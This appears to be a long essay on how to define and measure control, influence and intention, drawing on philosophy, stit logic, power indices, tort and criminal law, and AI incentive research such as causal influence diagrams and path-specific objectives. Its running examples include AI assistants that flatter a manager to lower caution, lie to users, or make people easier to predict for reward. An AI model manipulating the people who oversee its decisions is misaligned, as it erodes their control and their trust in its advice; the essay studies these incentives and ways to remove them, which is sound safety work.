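Engineers can test more directly whether a system controls something by disturbing that thing and seeing whether the system brings it back. Suppose that for every degree a room falls below its target temperature, a heater adds enough warmth to raise the room by 9°C. Someone opens a window, which would cool the room by 10°C if the heater's output stayed the same. The room settles e degrees below the target, where e = 10 − 9e, so it cools by only 1°C. Something is evidently opposing the cooling. To check that it is the heater, the engineer can disconnect the thermometer, hold the heater's output steady and open the window again. If the heater was responsible, the room should now cool by the full 10°C.

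This kind of control can be hard to see in ordinary records. An excellent heater keeps the room at its target temperature in any weather, so its output varies a great deal while the temperature hardly changes. The mutual information between the two is then close to zero, meaning that knowing the output reveals almost nothing about the temperature. Anyone who relied on that measure would wrongly conclude that the heater had almost no influence on the room.

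The same test separates the two assistants. After the manager has accepted the price, a colleague points out a problem with data protection, and the manager withdraws the approval. The first assistant has nothing more to send, so the contract fails, while the second answers the new objection and gets the approval back. This one recovery is only weak evidence of how the second assistant would respond to objections that nobody has tried.

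Shepherd describes the engineer's sense of control as applying to any system we can model as having goal states and processes that drive it towards them, so this kind of control does not require an agent.

### What people judge when the odds are equal

Making an act more robust usually makes it more likely to succeed, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters to people. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) tried to separate robustness from likelihood of success.

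In the first experiment, 102 participants watched a player throw a dart, and where it landed determined whether the player rolled one, two or three dice. The player won if the dice totalled six or more, which happens in 1 of 6 rolls with one die, 26 of 36 with two and 206 of 216 with three. Half the participants rated how responsible the player was for the result, and the other half rated how far the player had caused it. Both ratings were higher for wins with more dice, even when the total was exactly six each time. But extra dice also made a win more probable, so that may be why the ratings rose.

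The second experiment kept the probability of scoring the same for two kinds of footballer. One kind bent free kicks around the defensive wall, while the other shot straight at it and scored only if the defenders happened to move. Participants rated the players who bent the ball as more responsible for their goals. The difference was clear in one version with 22 people, fell short of statistical significance in another with 20, and was significant in a repeat with 46. However, the question asked how "responsible and praiseworthy" the player was, and a curved shot may simply look more skilful.

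The third experiment used an exam for a job at Google. It would cover either algorithms or cryptography, and the candidates did not know which. They could divide their study time between the topics or bet on one of them:

| Preparation | Chance of passing if algorithms comes up | Chance if cryptography comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days on both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 days on cryptography only | 30% | 70% | 50% |
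| 5 days on both | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 days on cryptography only | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The exam topic was cryptography. Twenty students rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, the responsibility of the candidates who passed. Candidates who had studied both topics averaged 69.8, and those who had studied only cryptography averaged 52.8. Yet once the topic was known, the cryptography-only group had the better chance of passing.

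The fourth experiment repeated this with 60 students. Half rated responsibility, and half rated how much the studying had caused the result. Responsibility ratings were again higher for candidates who had studied both topics, but causal ratings were lower for them (63.6) than for candidates who had studied only cryptography (76.4). Grinfeld and colleagues think that people judging responsibility take the candidate's point of view before the exam, whereas people judging causal strength use what they know about the actual topic. The causal ratings also fit how much difference the studying made. When cryptography was on the exam, three days on that topic alone raised the chance of passing from 30% to 70%, while three days on both raised it only to 50%.

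The ratings of failed candidates don't fit this pattern. Studying both topics makes the chance of failing just as stable as the chance of passing, so if responsibility depended only on robustness, candidates who had studied both should also have been rated more responsible for failing. Participants rated them less responsible, at 46.9 compared with 67.2 for candidates who had studied only the wrong topic. The researchers suggest that people measure robustness relative to the agent's goal. None of the experiments asked about control, so they support the proposal only if judgments of responsibility partly reflect control.

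### Remote consequences in tort

Grinfeld and colleagues also mention a chain of events in which a lit match on a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurers lose a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. If any link had been different, the match would not have led to the death. In tort law, such harm is considered too remote, but the main tests concern what the defendant could have foreseen and which risks made the conduct careless.

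*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928, arose from a similarly fragile chain of events. Two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock brought some scales down on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing further along the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, held that the railway had not wronged her, because nothing about the package suggested any danger to someone so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought the law has to stop tracing consequences somewhere, but that where it stops is a matter of "practical politics".

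A robustness test would give the same result as Cardozo's, since a package of books would have hurt nobody. The *Wagon Mound* cases show that foreseeability is a different test. In 1951 a ship of that name spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding, and caught fire. The Privy Council, a court in London that heard Australian appeals, ruled in 1961 that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the damage to the wharf, because they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1966 the owners of two other ships damaged by the fire won their claim in the same court because, on the evidence in that case, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. The spill was an equally robust cause of the fire in both cases, and only the findings about foresight differed.

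Courts also care less than Shepherd about how an outcome comes about. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

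Coincidences are closer to sensitive causation. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*, a Pennsylvania case from 1899, a tram driver was speeding when a gale blew a tree onto his tram. At a lawful speed he would have been somewhere else when it fell. The court held that his speeding did not defeat his claim against the borough, since a higher speed might just as easily have carried him past the tree. Speeding makes collisions more likely, but it doesn't make a tree more likely to fall. Many courts similarly ask whether the harm in a case was among the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

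Sometimes, though, legal liability does not depend on how sensitive the outcome was to circumstances. A person who carelessly injures someone with an unusually thin skull is normally liable for the full injury, even if the same blow would only have bruised almost anyone else.

### Lucky shots

If control requires repeatable success, flukes like Frankie's home run do not count. Frost, Paul and Shepherd (2021), in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*, debate whether that requirement is too strict. Shepherd's last school basketball game ended when an opponent with his back to the basket threw an ugly shot that spun off the rim and in. Shepherd denies that the player sank it intentionally, because the player had so little control over whether it went in. Frost replies that the shot was not like winning a lottery, because the player knew where the basket was and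 threw the ball towards it.

Frost then imagines a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease who fires wildly into a dark room and kills the intended victim. This would be first-degree murder, even though the shooter could almost never repeat the shot.

Shepherd answers that the basketball player controlled part of what he did, such as throwing the ball in roughly the right direction. In the shooter's case, Shepherd does not think that moral judgments should decide what counts as intentional, and he suggests that people may be fully responsible for things they did not do intentionally. This is a reasonable reply for anyone defining control, but it causes a problem for defining manipulation. If an AI sends a thousand people a clumsy lie and one of them believes it, the AI had little control over that person's belief. A definition of manipulation that required robust control would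 exclude that person's case, even though the lie worked.

Frost also objects that a success rate measures control without explaining it. Shepherd answers that control is whatever causal properties produce the success rate. This answer is enough to compare two assistants in circumstances someone has already tested, but predicting what they will do in new circumstances requires some knowledge of what those properties are.

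### Which circumstances count

The figures for the two assistants are calculated as if the ten objections were equally likely. If price, delivery and warranty came up on 90% of days, the first assistant would succeed on 90% of days, although it could still answer only three of the ten objections. Grinfeld and colleagues define robustness by counting circumstances, partly because people often do not know how likely each one is. They leave open how to compare an act that has a 5% chance of working in each of ten circumstances with one that has a 90% chance in only one.

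When considering which changes of circumstances matter, Woodward suggests leaving out those that are far-fetched or too distant from what actually happened. For a driver who hits ice at 60 miles per hour, 55 is a closer alternative than 30. He also thinks people give more weight to removing something that was present than to adding something that was not. People don't call Suzy's throw a sensitive cause of the broken bottle just because a steel barrier would have stopped her rock. But suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock if Suzy scratches her nose, and she does. The scratch is a sensitive cause, because without the promise it would not have led Billy to throw.

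Some nearby possibilities seem irrelevant to whether an agent controls an outcome. Carter and Shepherd discuss Simone, a trainee pilot whose instructors strap her into a cockpit while she is asleep. Today she wakes in a real plane and hits her targets accurately. She could easily have woken in a simulator, where she would have hit no real targets, yet her shots today seem well controlled.

Woodward responds to worries about subjectivity by specifying the circumstances. Two people may disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched and still agree that the bottle would survive if there were one. Shepherd similarly rejects the idea of a single basic level of control. An agent might succeed 80% of the time in one set of circumstances, 70% in another and 26% in a third, and averaging the three would hide the reasons for the differences.

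This lets a company choose the circumstances that suit it. If it tested its assistant only on unusually stubborn managers, it could report a low success rate and conclude that humans still controlled the decisions.

### Robust causes with no aim

A success rate can be high because the outcome would have happened anyway. If a manager approves nine contracts out of ten whatever the assistant sends, the assistant will succeed nine times out of ten without influencing the decision. So control requires the assistant to make a difference to the outcome, in addition to the outcome being robust.

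Even together, the two conditions are too broad. Woodward points out that a large meteor would have stopped him from writing his essay in almost any nearby circumstances in which it hit him. The meteor would have made a robust difference to whether he wrote the essay, but it would not have controlled it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl even passes the simplest form of the disturbance test, because it rolls back when someone pushes it. Neither the meteor nor the bowl has a sensor, so the engineer's second step, disconnecting the sensor, excludes both. The heater still qualifies. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can add the condition that the agent must be aiming at the outcome, as Kearns and Shepherd do for agents.

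Adding an aim does not settle every case, as Sarah Paul argues in the debate with Frost and colleagues. Suppose a man intends to spill his drink, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and spills it. The glass is so full that almost any movement would have spilled it, so his intention very reliably leads to success. Yet most philosophers would say that he lost control of his hand. Shepherd accepts that the man did exercise control if his plan specifies no particular way of spilling the drink and every route from the plan leads to a spill. He thinks this verdict seems wrong because people compare the shaking hand with a more deliberate spill. Paul thinks control depends on whether the man's hand moved because of what he intended or because the intention unnerved him, and his success rate could be the same either way.

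## The power both to bring about an outcome and to prevent it

On another proposal, controlling an outcome means having one option that guarantees it and another that rules it out. A bank's fraud filter does not control payments in this sense, even if its effect on them is very reliable, because it can stop a payment but cannot make a customer send one.

### Ensuring and preventing

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines this power precisely. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options open to an agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that gives the resulting world, a · e, for every option a and environment e. An outcome S is a set of possible worlds, such as all those in which a contract goes through.

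- The agent can ensure S if it has an option a such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- The agent can prevent S if it has an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e in E.
- The agent controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

For the assistant, the environment is the manager, who may approve a contract regardless of the advice, follow the advice, or reject the contract regardless of the advice. These are the three columns. The first two rows are the options the assistant has now, and the other two are powers the company could add.

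| Assistant's option | Manager would approve anyway | Manager would follow advice | Manager would reject anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend approval | Goes through | Goes through | Fails |
| Recommend rejection | Goes through | Fails | Fails |
| Veto the contract | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sign the contract | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

To ensure approval, the assistant needs a row in which the contract always goes through, and to prevent it, a row in which the contract always fails. If the assistant can only make recommendations, it has neither. With a veto, it can prevent approval but not ensure it, so it controls the outcome only if it can also sign the contract.

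The number of contracts in each column makes no difference. If the manager followed the advice on 98 contracts out of 100 and the other two columns had one contract each, the assistant would still control nothing. As long as the assistant can only recommend, the manager has complete control, because approving and rejecting both always work. This would be true even if the manager had followed every recommendation for years. Douer and Meyer's measure gives someone who always follows the machine a share of zero. Cartesian frames give a different answer because they describe what an agent could choose. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* sets aside what the agent actually does, so on this definition the manager can have control without ever exercising it.

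What an agent knows also affects what it controls. In Garrabrant's simplest example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather, so it controls only whether it carries one. If it can see the weather first, it also controls whether its choice matches the rain. Similarly, the faulty assistant that judges contracts by page count would control whether they went through if it could sign and veto them. But it would not control whether the decision suited the contract, because it can't tell good contracts from bad ones.

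In another version of the umbrella example, a meteor might strike before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does affects that world, so every outcome it can ensure must include the meteor, and every outcome it can prevent must exclude it. No outcome does both, so the agent controls nothing. An assistant with full power to sign would also lose its control over approvals if the supplier might go bankrupt first. One solution is to say explicitly that the assistant controls whether the contract goes through, provided that the supplier stays in business. Ruling out circumstances can never reduce what an agent controls, so the choice of circumstances matters here as much as it does for robustness.

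### Vetoes

Once the assistant has a veto, the manager can no longer ensure that a contract is approved. Either of them can block it, but approval requires both, so they control the outcome only together.

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman separately measured the power that voting rules give to start collective action and the power they give to block it. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) gives the formulas. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ ways to vote for or against a proposal. Let w be the number that pass it, and let h be the number of those that would fail if one particular voter withdrew support. That voter's power to prevent action is h/w, and their power to initiate action is h/(2ⁿ − w).

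If a contract needs approval from both the assistant and the manager, their votes can combine in four ways, and the contract passes only when both vote yes. The assistant could block it in that case by switching to no, so its power to prevent is 1/1, or 1. The contract fails in the other three cases. The assistant could reverse only the one in which the manager votes yes, so its power to initiate is 1/3.

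A fire alarm is the opposite case. If any of ten people can set it off, each has a power to initiate of 1, but a power to prevent of only 1/1,023, because the alarm stays silent only if all ten leave it alone. Leech mentions the United States at the International Monetary Fund, where the voting system guarantees it a veto over certain important decisions but does not let it dictate them.

These figures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, because they are meant to measure what the rules allow. They don't predict how often a manager will agree with an assistant.

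### Seeing to it that something happens

Garrabrant's definition concerns having control. Philosophers have also developed a logic for exercising it, called stit, from "sees to it that". It pictures the future as a branching tree. An agent usually cannot choose a single future, but by acting it can rule some out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), an agent sees to an outcome, in the stricter of two versions, if it meets two conditions:

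- Positive condition: the outcome happens in every future that the agent's choice leaves open.
- Negative condition: when the agent chose, there was at least one possible future in which the outcome did not happen.

An assistant that vetoes a contract while the manager is still undecided meets both conditions, so it sees to it that the contract fails. If the supplier has already gone bankrupt, the contract will fail anyway, so the veto meets only the positive condition. An assistant that recommends approval doesn't see to it that the contract goes through, even if the manager agrees, because the manager could have refused.

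This logic easily handles some cases of overdetermination. Suppose the assistant and a company lawyer both veto the contract at the same moment. Neither veto is a but-for cause, since the other would have been enough. But the contract might have gone through until then, and each veto guaranteed that it would fail, so the assistant and the lawyer each saw to it that the contract failed.

van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, use the logic to separate control from weaker powers. If [i]φ means that agent i guarantees φ, and ◇ means "it is possible that", then control over φ is ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ: the agent can guarantee φ, and it can guarantee the opposite. A weaker condition combines ability with opportunity. The agent can guarantee φ, and φ might otherwise not happen. An assistant with a veto meets the weaker condition for stopping a contract,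 but doesn't have control.

They discuss the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they can do, and suggest that control may be too much to require. The veto supports this suggestion, because a company could reasonably give an assistant the duty to stop unlawful contracts without also giving it the power to force them through.

When several agents act in turn, control can also pass from one to another. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) uses the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Beach's lawyer asked for clemency in 2014. A state board could either refuse the request or recommend it to the Governor, who would then decide. At the start, each of them could keep Beach in prison, but neither could guarantee his release. If the board recommended clemency, the Governor could either release him or keep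 him in prison.

Suppose the Governor then freed Beach. Shi would hold both the board and the Governor responsible in one sense, because each could have prevented the release. But neither would be responsible for seeing to it that Beach was freed. That requires an agent to be able to guarantee the outcome from the beginning, to keep that ability throughout, and to remove the last chance of a different outcome. The Governor would meet only the third condition.

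Shi supports the requirement with the example of a doctor who leaves a critically ill patient untreated for six days and on the seventh gives a treatment that is certain to work. The treatment guaranteed the cure, but the patient might have died before then, so the doctor deserves no praise for seeing to it that the patient recovered.

### Influence through rational choices

Lorini and Sartor (2015), in *Influence and Responsibility*, apply stit logic to agents who act through other agents. They analyse an agent's responsibility for causing another agent to break a rule, and compare it with the law on accomplices. Their 2021 account builds up to the concept of control in steps.

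One agent influences another to do something if it ensures that every rational choice open to the other leads to that act. Suppose a manager has to buy a machine and can choose only from the offers that an assistant lists in the purchasing system. The offers cost £80,000, £90,000 and £100,000, and the manager wants the cheapest. If the assistant removes the £80,000 offer, the only rational choice left is the one at £90,000. The manager could still act irrationally and buy the £100,000 machine, so the assistant has guaranteed only what a rational manager would buy.

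Influence in this sense is already much stronger than in the everyday sense. The first assistant's recommendation to approve a contract raises the manager's approval rate from 20% to 90%. Most people would call that a large influence, but it does not count as influence here if the manager has sensible reasons for rejecting the other 10%, because some rational choices then still lead to rejection.

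For Lorini and Sartor, control is the ability to exercise the influence that values require. Suppose the £80,000 machine has no safety guard and the company ought not to buy it. The assistant has control because it can prevent a rational manager from buying the machine by removing it from the list. If it leaves the machine on the list and the manager buys it, the assistant can be responsible because it failed to use that control.

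Because the definition mentions values, two people could agree about everything an assistant can do and still disagree about whether it has control. That may be acceptable in a theory of responsibility, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to measure control before arguing about values.

Lorini and Sartor also leave changes to beliefs and preferences for later work. Their account covers removing an offer, because that changes the manager's options. It would need to be extended to define manipulation that works by changing beliefs, such as the chatbot's lie to the pensioner or a false claim to the manager that the supplier has withdrawn the offer.

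### When nothing is guaranteed

Outside simple models, an agent can rarely guarantee an outcome. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, objects that stit logic treats every choice as successful, when someone may push a door and fail to open it because, unknown to them, a person on the other side is holding it shut. Broersen's version represents choices that the agent believes have at least a chance c of success. *What Agents Can Probably Enforce* argues that the "all-or-nothing" standard of guaranteed success suits life-critical systems and space missions, but that a reasonable likelihood of success is often enough.

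A two-way version of this idea needs a probability threshold, t. An agent controls an outcome if one of its options gives the outcome at least a probability t of happening and another gives it at least a probability t of not happening. The assistant can give a contract a 90% chance of going through by recommending approval, or an 80% chance of failing by recommending rejection. It therefore controls the outcome if t is 80% but not if t is 81%, even though the assistant and the manager are the same in both cases.

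The threshold can also count one assistant as having control while excluding another that has a larger effect on the outcome. Suppose another company's manager approves 75% of contracts after favourable advice and none after unfavourable advice. That assistant changes the approval rate by 75 percentage points, while the first changes it by 70. But with a threshold of 80%, only the first has control.

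Thresholds also cause a problem when one outcome leads to another. Suppose every contract the manager approves goes to a director, who signs 90% of them. With a threshold of 85%, the assistant can bring about the manager's approval, and that approval is enough to bring about the director's signature. But the assistant cannot bring about the signature, because the probability of both steps happening is 90% of 90%, or 81%. This could not happen if bringing about an outcome meant guaranteeing it.

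Another choice is which circumstances to average over. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) calls an outcome manageable if the agent has an option that makes it likely enough in every environment. Suppose one contract in ten is a property lease, and after favourable advice the manager approves 45% of leases and 95% of everything else. The average is still 90%, but if leases count as a separate environment, the assistant can guarantee only a 45% chance of approval.

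We can avoid the threshold by asking only whether the agent could have made the outcome less likely. Streit proposes this as a test of responsibility in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*. In his example, Alice and Bob are made to shoot someone, and each can secretly load a blank instead of a bullet. Both load bullets, and the victim dies. One bullet alone might have killed the victim, so neither could have guaranteed survival, even if the other's choice were fixed. But if one bullet kills half the time and two always kill, Alice could have cut the risk of death from 100% to 50% by loading a blank.

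Streit's test seems right about Alice's responsibility, but it is much too weak for control. Alice would still pass if she could have cut the risk only from 100% to 99%. Without a threshold, the test requires only that she could have made some difference, and control was supposed to require more than that.

So the reason for choosing a threshold has to come from outside the definition, such as how bad it would be to rely on the assistant and be wrong. A company might accept 80% for stationery orders and demand 99.9% for a system that shuts down a reactor. The company could also report both probabilities without using the word "control".

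### Power that nobody used

Suppose the assistant has a veto, does nothing, and an unlawful contract goes through. Many formal accounts would count the unused veto as a reason to hold the assistant responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) interprets "could have done otherwise" as having had a strategy, at some point in the process, to prevent the outcome. In its missile-launch example, three agents each had such a strategy, so all three are responsible.

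An agent may have an option that would prevent an outcome but not know which option it is. For example, an assistant might be able to veto a contract only by entering the right one of ten codes, without knowing which one works. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) therefore bases what it calls strategic responsibility on whether the agent had the power to prevent the outcome given what it knew, and treats causal responsibility separately. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) connects strategic responsibility with responsibility as a capacity, and causal responsibility with responsibility as a cause.

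Control and influence need separate treatment because an unused power reveals little about how an outcome came about. Suppose a manager signs a contract that an AI assistant could have vetoed. The assistant had the same veto whether it wrote the argument that persuaded the manager to sign or sat idle all week. Its failure to use the veto passes the but-for test, since a veto would have stopped the contract, but so does the inaction of everyone else who could have stopped it, including a technician who could have cut off the building's electricity. An unused power to bring something about shows even less. If the assistant could have signed the contract but the manager signed it first, the assistant's power to sign played no part in the outcome.

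However, a power can have effects even when nobody uses it. Suppliers who know about the veto may stop proposing unlawful contracts. The company could test this by removing the veto, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the proposals change. A change would be evidence that the veto affects what suppliers propose, which can't be inferred from its existence alone.

The law on omissions also treats the power to prevent harm as insufficient for liability. In English and American law, a stranger who watches someone drown is not normally liable, however easy the rescue would have been, but a person with a duty to act may be. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper at an English railway crossing went to lunch and left the gate open. A train hit a hay cart and killed a man, and the gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter because his job was to keep the gate shut. He could have prevented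 the collision but not ensured it, because it also required a train and a cart to arrive together. The court therefore required a duty and the power to prevent the outcome, which is only half of what Garrabrant means by control.

Under German law, a stranger who fails to give reasonable help in an emergency can be imprisoned for up to a year. The offence is failing to help, and the law does not treat the stranger as having killed anyone.

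Similarly, a person usually has no duty to stop another adult from causing harm, but taking charge of someone can create one. In 1962 seven young offenders escaped at night from a work party on an island off the south coast of England and damaged a yacht. The owners alleged that the three officers in charge had gone to bed. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), the House of Lords held that the officers could owe the owners a duty of care, largely because the officers had the power and the responsibility to supervise the offenders.

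An employer may have to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness. To decide whether a worker is an employee, American courts consider, among other things, whether the company had the right to control how the work was done. The company need not have used that right. In *Humble Oil & Refining Co. v. Martin* (1949), a car rolled out of a Texas filling station and injured a man and his two daughters. The court held the oil company liable because it set the station's hours, paid a substantial part of its costs and left the operator little discretion. In *Hoover v. Sun Oil Co.* (1965), a Delaware court held that Sun Oil was not liable for a fire at another station. Sun Oil's representative visited every week and gave advice, but the operator was free to ignore it.

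This test concerns control over how someone works, which a person can have without controlling the outcome, and vice versa. A customer who hires an independent builder can decide whether a wall gets built, but is not normally liable if the builder carelessly drops a brick on a passer-by. A delivery company that can dictate its driver's route and speed may be liable for a crash, even though it could not have guaranteed the crash or, once the van had left, prevented it.

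## Aiming at the outcome: incentives and intention

The faulty assistant that judged contracts by page count was not aiming at approval. It would have kept giving the same advice even if that advice had started to make the manager less likely to approve. It therefore fails the condition that an agent must choose an act because the act would lead to the outcome.

Researchers have tried two ways of applying this condition to AI systems. One is to work out from the system's reward what it would gain by influencing the outcome. The other is to check whether the system would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

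### Causal influence diagrams

To work out what a system would gain, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams. These are causal models with three kinds of node:

- A decision node is something the agent chooses, such as the assistant's recommendation.
- A chance node is any other variable, such as the price of the contract or the manager's decision.
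- A utility node is the reward the agent tries to make as large as possible.

An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Every node except the decision has an equation. The decision gets one only when the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what it knows. An optimal policy has the highest expected reward.

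Suppose a developer gives the assistant one point for each contract the manager approves. The main part of the diagram is then recommendation → manager's decision → reward.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its reward depends on how its decision affects that variable. To check this, we keep the agent's actual decision but give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision. In symbols, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

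E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward and both averages take into account what the agent knows.

If we ignore differences between contracts, the assistant does best by recommending approval every time, which earns it 0.9 points per contract. If the manager decided as though the assistant had recommended rejection, the assistant would earn 0.2. The two figures differ, so the assistant has an incentive to influence the manager's decision.

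Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone can rule out such an incentive. An incentive to influence X is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. For example, recommending approval may also lengthen the legal department's queue. If the queue doesn't affect the reward, the assistant has no incentive to influence it, even if its recommendations reliably do.

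Now suppose the developer gives the assistant one point for each correct forecast of the manager's decisions. If the manager never sees the forecasts, they cannot affect the decisions, so the assistant has no incentive to influence what the manager decides. When a contract has a 60% chance of approval, the assistant does best by forecasting approval, which will be right 60% of the time.

If the manager reads the forecast before deciding, the forecast can affect the assistant's reward by changing the manager's decision. If the manager treats forecasts like recommendations, a forecast of approval will be right 90% of the time and a forecast of rejection 80% of the time. Either is better than 60%, so the assistant gains by making the manager easier to predict. Rewarding accuracy removes the incentive only if the forecasts cannot affect what they predict. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar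 risk with a system that recommends posts and earns rewards for clicks. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

A path means that some set of equations for the diagram would produce an incentive, but the actual equations may not. The manager who never opens the recommendations could have the same diagram as the one who follows them, but the equation for the first manager's decision would not depend on the recommendations.

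### Changes the agent could not make

An older concept, the value of control, measures how much more reward the agent could get if it could also set a variable directly, whether or not it has any way of doing so.

Suppose half the contracts are overpriced, and after favourable advice the manager approves 85% of those and 95% of the rest, or 90% overall. If the assistant could set prices, it could raise the approval rate to 95%, so the price has a positive value of control. But the assistant's recommendation cannot affect the price, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on it.

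Conversely, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive even when the value of control is zero. If a manager always follows the assistant's advice, the assistant already gets every contract approved by recommending approval. Making the decision itself would not increase its reward, so the value of control is zero. But its reward would fall from one point to zero if the manager decided as though the advice had been to reject, so the assistant still has an instrumental control incentive. A low value of control can therefore mean that the agent already has all the control it could use.

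### Removing the incentive but not the influence

Developers may want a system to influence some things but to have no incentive to influence others. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The paper's method calculates the reward using the value the delicate variable would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

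For example, an assistant that earns points for approvals can send the manager one of three messages. The delicate variable is the manager's caution, and the default message is a plain summary. A detailed summary answers more of the manager's questions, but it also looks so thorough that the manager becomes less cautious.

| Message | Actual approvals out of 100 | Approvals if the manager stayed as cautious as after a plain summary |
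|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 60 | 60 |
| Flattery | 80 | 55 |
| Detailed summary | 75 | 65 |

An assistant rewarded for actual approvals would choose flattery. With a path-specific objective, its rewards are the figures in the last column, so it chooses the detailed summary. That summary also makes the manager less cautious, which leads to 10 more approved contracts, but the assistant isn't rewarded for this effect.

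Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects can be systematic. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. Proving that a variable is stable is an open problem. The method is also hard to apply when effects build up over several steps, because experiments alone generally cannot supply the figures in the last column. Nobody can send a manager the detailed summary and also give them the caution they would have had after reading the plain one, so the developer has to rely on a causal model.

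Another approach is to shorten the paths. *MONA* (2025) analyses a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over time, which gives the system an incentive to influence every later state that affects the reward. *MONA* uses the path test to prove that its method removes the incentives to influence later states.

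If control requires an aim, the assistant that sends the detailed summary does not control how cautious the manager is. That may be right, but it should not reassure the company much.

### The insurance fire

An incentive gives a system a reason to influence something, but the system may have acted for another reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention behind an act. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another act would have been at least as good for it, had that act also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

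In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car, and it does. Suppose the insurance pays £20,000 and the garage is worth £5,000, so the fire leaves Bob £15,000 better off. We can now guarantee each outcome in turn and see whether he would still want the fire:

- If the £20,000 were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth £20,000 to him, which is better than £15,000. So he intended to collect the insurance.
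- If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still be worth nothing to him. So he did not intend to destroy the car.

The formal version compares the agent's policy, π, with an alternative, π̂. The agent intends a set of outcomes if E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with those outcomes fixed as they would be under π], and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. If someone gives to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, the definition counts all of them as intended. It does not count the charity's newsletter, which the donor receives but does not care about.

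Intention requires the same causal path as the incentive, from the agent's decision through the outcome to the reward. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. In an example they take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

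Because this definition ties intention to causation, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that it believes would happen whatever it did. If each of the three London police marksmen who fired a fatal shot had been certain that the other two would hit the man, then by this definition none of them would have intentionally caused his death. A definition of control that used this account of intention would therefore have the problem of the two fires again, because it would depend on whether the agent believed its action made a difference.

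### Side effects in law

Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what someone is trying to achieve, from indirect or oblique intent, which covers side effects that the person knows are almost certain. Ward and colleagues' definition captures only direct intent. If someone blows up a plane to collect insurance on it, the passengers' deaths would not count as intended under this definition, though they usually would under criminal law.

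English law sets a high standard for treating a side effect as intended. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. The House of Lords held that if the man's purpose was not to kill or seriously injure the child, the jury could find that he intended such harm only if it was virtually certain and he knew it. The trial judge had told the jury that a substantial risk was enough, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

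Tort law has a similar rule. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he could be liable for battery without wanting to hurt her, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

Some offences, however, require more than knowledge. In *R v Steane* (1947), a British actor had broadcast on German radio during the war after threats to send his family to a concentration camp. The charge required intent to assist the enemy. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his conviction because the jury could have concluded that he was only trying to save his family.

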